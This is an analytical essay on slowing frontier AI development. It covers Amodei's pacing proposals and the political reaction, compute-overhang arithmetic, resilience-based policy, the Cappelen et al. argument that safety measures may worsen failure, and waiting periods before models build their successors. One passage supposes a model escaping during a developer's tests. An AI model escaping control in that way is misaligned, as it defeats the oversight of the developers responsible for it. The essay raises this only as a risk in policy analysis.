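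Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes an extra year or two now would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support.

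The essay is better evidence of what a well-informed developer fears than of how likely those fears are to come true. Amodei does not show how he arrived at 6 to 12 months, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the lead of companies such as his own. But other people can check the forecast once the period it covers ends in September 2027.

### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump has also cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

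Amodei answers that the United States has time to be careful if it protects its lead, and he wants to stop China from buying advanced chips or using American data centres from abroad. This reasonably answers the fear of falling behind, but it makes a worldwide agreement harder, because China would have to cooperate with a country that was trying to restrict its access to chips.

The government did agree to two measures, neither of which limits compute. In late September the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that supports outside checks on developers, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

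On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly they could use new models to build better ones. It could allow the government to block a model's training or use if the model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. A power to block training would go beyond SB 53 and the European thresholds, because it could stop a contribution before a developer made it.

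Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The delay shows that a company can slow down by itself for a short time, but competitors did not have to match it.

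Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they would have much force. He expects that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law without taking the exercise seriously, and he says embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised.

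By early December, Congress had not passed a law of this kind. Many senior Democrats had privately preferred to wait for the next Congress before publishing a bill, according to *AI Tech Brief*, and their party takes control in January 2027. Democrats also disagree about whether to freeze data centre construction or keep building to stay ahead of China.

### Would a pause store up a larger jump?

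A pause in training might not stop companies from buying chips. When the pause ended, they could use all the new chips at once and train a much larger model than any before. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

If the compute available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year with or without a pause, the first model trained after a two-year pause could use 25 times as much compute as the last one before it. Without a pause, developers would reach that level in several smaller steps and could test each model along the way. The Kosi's embankments had a similar effect, because they held the river in place while silt continued to build up.

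In this example, the pause removes the intermediate models, which would have given warning, though it never makes a model of any given size arrive sooner. Governments could restore those steps by lifting the limit gradually. If they allowed the largest training run to double every three months, developers would need five doublings, or 15 months, to use the full 25-fold increase. The overhang would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the pause, although they would still have reason to buy some to serve customers of existing models.

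The length of the delay greatly affects the danger. At fivefold annual growth, only about 20 per cent more compute accumulates during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. A pause of several years that ended suddenly, perhaps because one country withdrew from the agreement, would be much more dangerous.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should mainly make society more resilient to AI failures and misuse. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They argue that limits on who can have powerful AI become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and also leave the technology with a few companies, so that a fault at one of them affects everyone.

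Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, there is often no way to tell whether the request comes from a criminal or an ordinary business. They would therefore rely on defences elsewhere, such as email filters and browser warnings. These also work against criminals who don't use AI, so they are worthwhile even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

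Their argument is persuasive for harms that people can survive and learn from, but weaker if AI capabilities grow faster than defenders can respond. In less than six months, the best models learned to complete AISI's simulated network attack, and open-weight models are only months behind. Slow adoption also gives little protection against a model that escapes during a developer's tests, since nobody else has to adopt it first.

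Resilience and slower AI development can support each other. For example, a hospital that needs a year to replace insecure software benefits from an extra year before criminals have better tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defenses, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

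### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would only make the fall worse. They suggest that AI safety measures may do the same by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument has four premises:

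1. A failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI is likely to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

The authors present this as a puzzle because the premises look plausible but most people would reject the conclusion. Few people would resolve it by denying the fourth premise, so the other three matter most.

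An invented example helps to test them. Suppose AI's power rises by one level a year for ten years, after which it can no longer fail. A failure in year 1 costs 1 unit, one in year 2 costs 4, and one in year 10 costs 100. Better safety lowers the chance of failure in each year. The table gives the expected cost over the ten years:

| Chance of failure each year | First failure only | First failure only, if a cap stops power at level 3 | Every failure, if development continues |
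|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 3.7 | 192.5 |
| 10% | 19.1 | 4.6 | 38.5 |
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

The second column supports part of the argument. Moderate safety measures, which reduce the yearly chance of failure from 50 per cent to 10, more than triple the expected cost of the first failure because the failure tends to come later. Very good measures, which reduce the yearly chance to 1 per cent, bring the expected cost below its original level because the chance of a failure over the decade falls from near certainty to less than 10 per cent.

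Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that good, because fallible people have to carry out safety measures and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage. They also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, with danger sometimes ahead. If the risk continued forever and the yearly chance of failure never fell below some fixed level above zero, failure would eventually be certain. But if the chance started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 20 per cent. The first premise therefore depends on whether safety can keep improving as AI becomes more powerful, which nobody has established either way.

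The second premise is plausible for a single failure, but comparing only first failures leaves out what happens afterwards. In the last column, AI keeps its power after each failure and development continues, so every improvement in safety reduces the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every later climb. That reply works if every fall sends the climber back to the ground, but AI developers keep their chips and know-how after a failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. The argument would be stronger if the first disaster led governments to end AI development permanently, because a small early disaster could then prevent a larger one.

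The third premise does not hold for a lasting cap, because such a cap stops the climb instead of helping the climber get higher. In the table, the cap lowers the expected damage from the first failure at every level of safety. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some research as possible consequences of their argument. The argument is therefore a better objection to measures that reassure people and attract more investment in powerful AI than to limits on the build-up. Slowing development could fall into either group, depending on whether developers would have gone on to the same level of power anyway.

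### Restricting ordinary uses

Limits on training would directly affect a small number of companies, while limits on ordinary uses would affect hundreds of millions of people, including a patient who wants a diagnosis in plain language and a shopkeeper who can't afford a programmer. The case for restricting all these uses holds only if they add to the same stock, and most of them do not add directly to AI's capabilities, since a task such as translating a letter does not change the model.

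Ordinary uses can still contribute indirectly by paying for the next model. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and spends all of it on training compute, and its training compute grows fivefold a year. A customer who pays $20 a month adds $240 a year, or about one part in 200 million of that spending. The developer then reaches every later level of training compute about a tenth of a second sooner. If postponing those levels by a year were worth more than about $80 billion to society, the expected harm from a year's subscription would exceed its price.

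This calculation exaggerates the effect, because developers have other costs and investors might replace the missing money. Even if it were accurate, a cap or fee on training would be a better remedy than a restriction on customers. People could still translate letters, but their payments could no longer fund unlimited growth in training. Some companies also train on customers' conversations, and governments could restrict that without restricting the conversations themselves.

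If the stock is society's lost resilience, a cap on the total number of AI uses would be a poor limit because it would treat harmful and helpful uses alike. A fraudster who clones a voice adds to the damage, but a hospital that uses AI to find flaws in its software repairs some of it. A student who relies on AI for every essay may lose a skill, while another may learn faster. Rules against fraud, or for jobs where lost skill is dangerous, could limit much of the harm and keep most of the benefits.

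Using a model to build its successor adds directly to the stock of AI capability. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model this way. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first, according to InfoCom.

Suppose developing a new model takes 182 days without help from the latest one, and that the latest model speeds up the work from the day its developer may use it:

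| Speed-up from the latest model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 98 days | 121 days | 136 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

When the model only doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait adds less than 8 per cent to the development time. When it makes research ten times faster, a 90-day wait makes development take more than five times as long. The rule would therefore slow developers only slightly while AI gave modest help, and most when runaway progress became a risk. The effect would be smaller if developers used the previous model during the wait, as they probably would.

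A waiting period would also be easier to enforce than a limit on ordinary uses, because only a few companies train leading models and embedded evaluators could check how the companies use them. The evaluators would still have to decide what counts as building a successor. For example, an engineer might use the new model to fix ordinary software that the training team also needs, or safety researchers might need its help to make the next model less dangerous.
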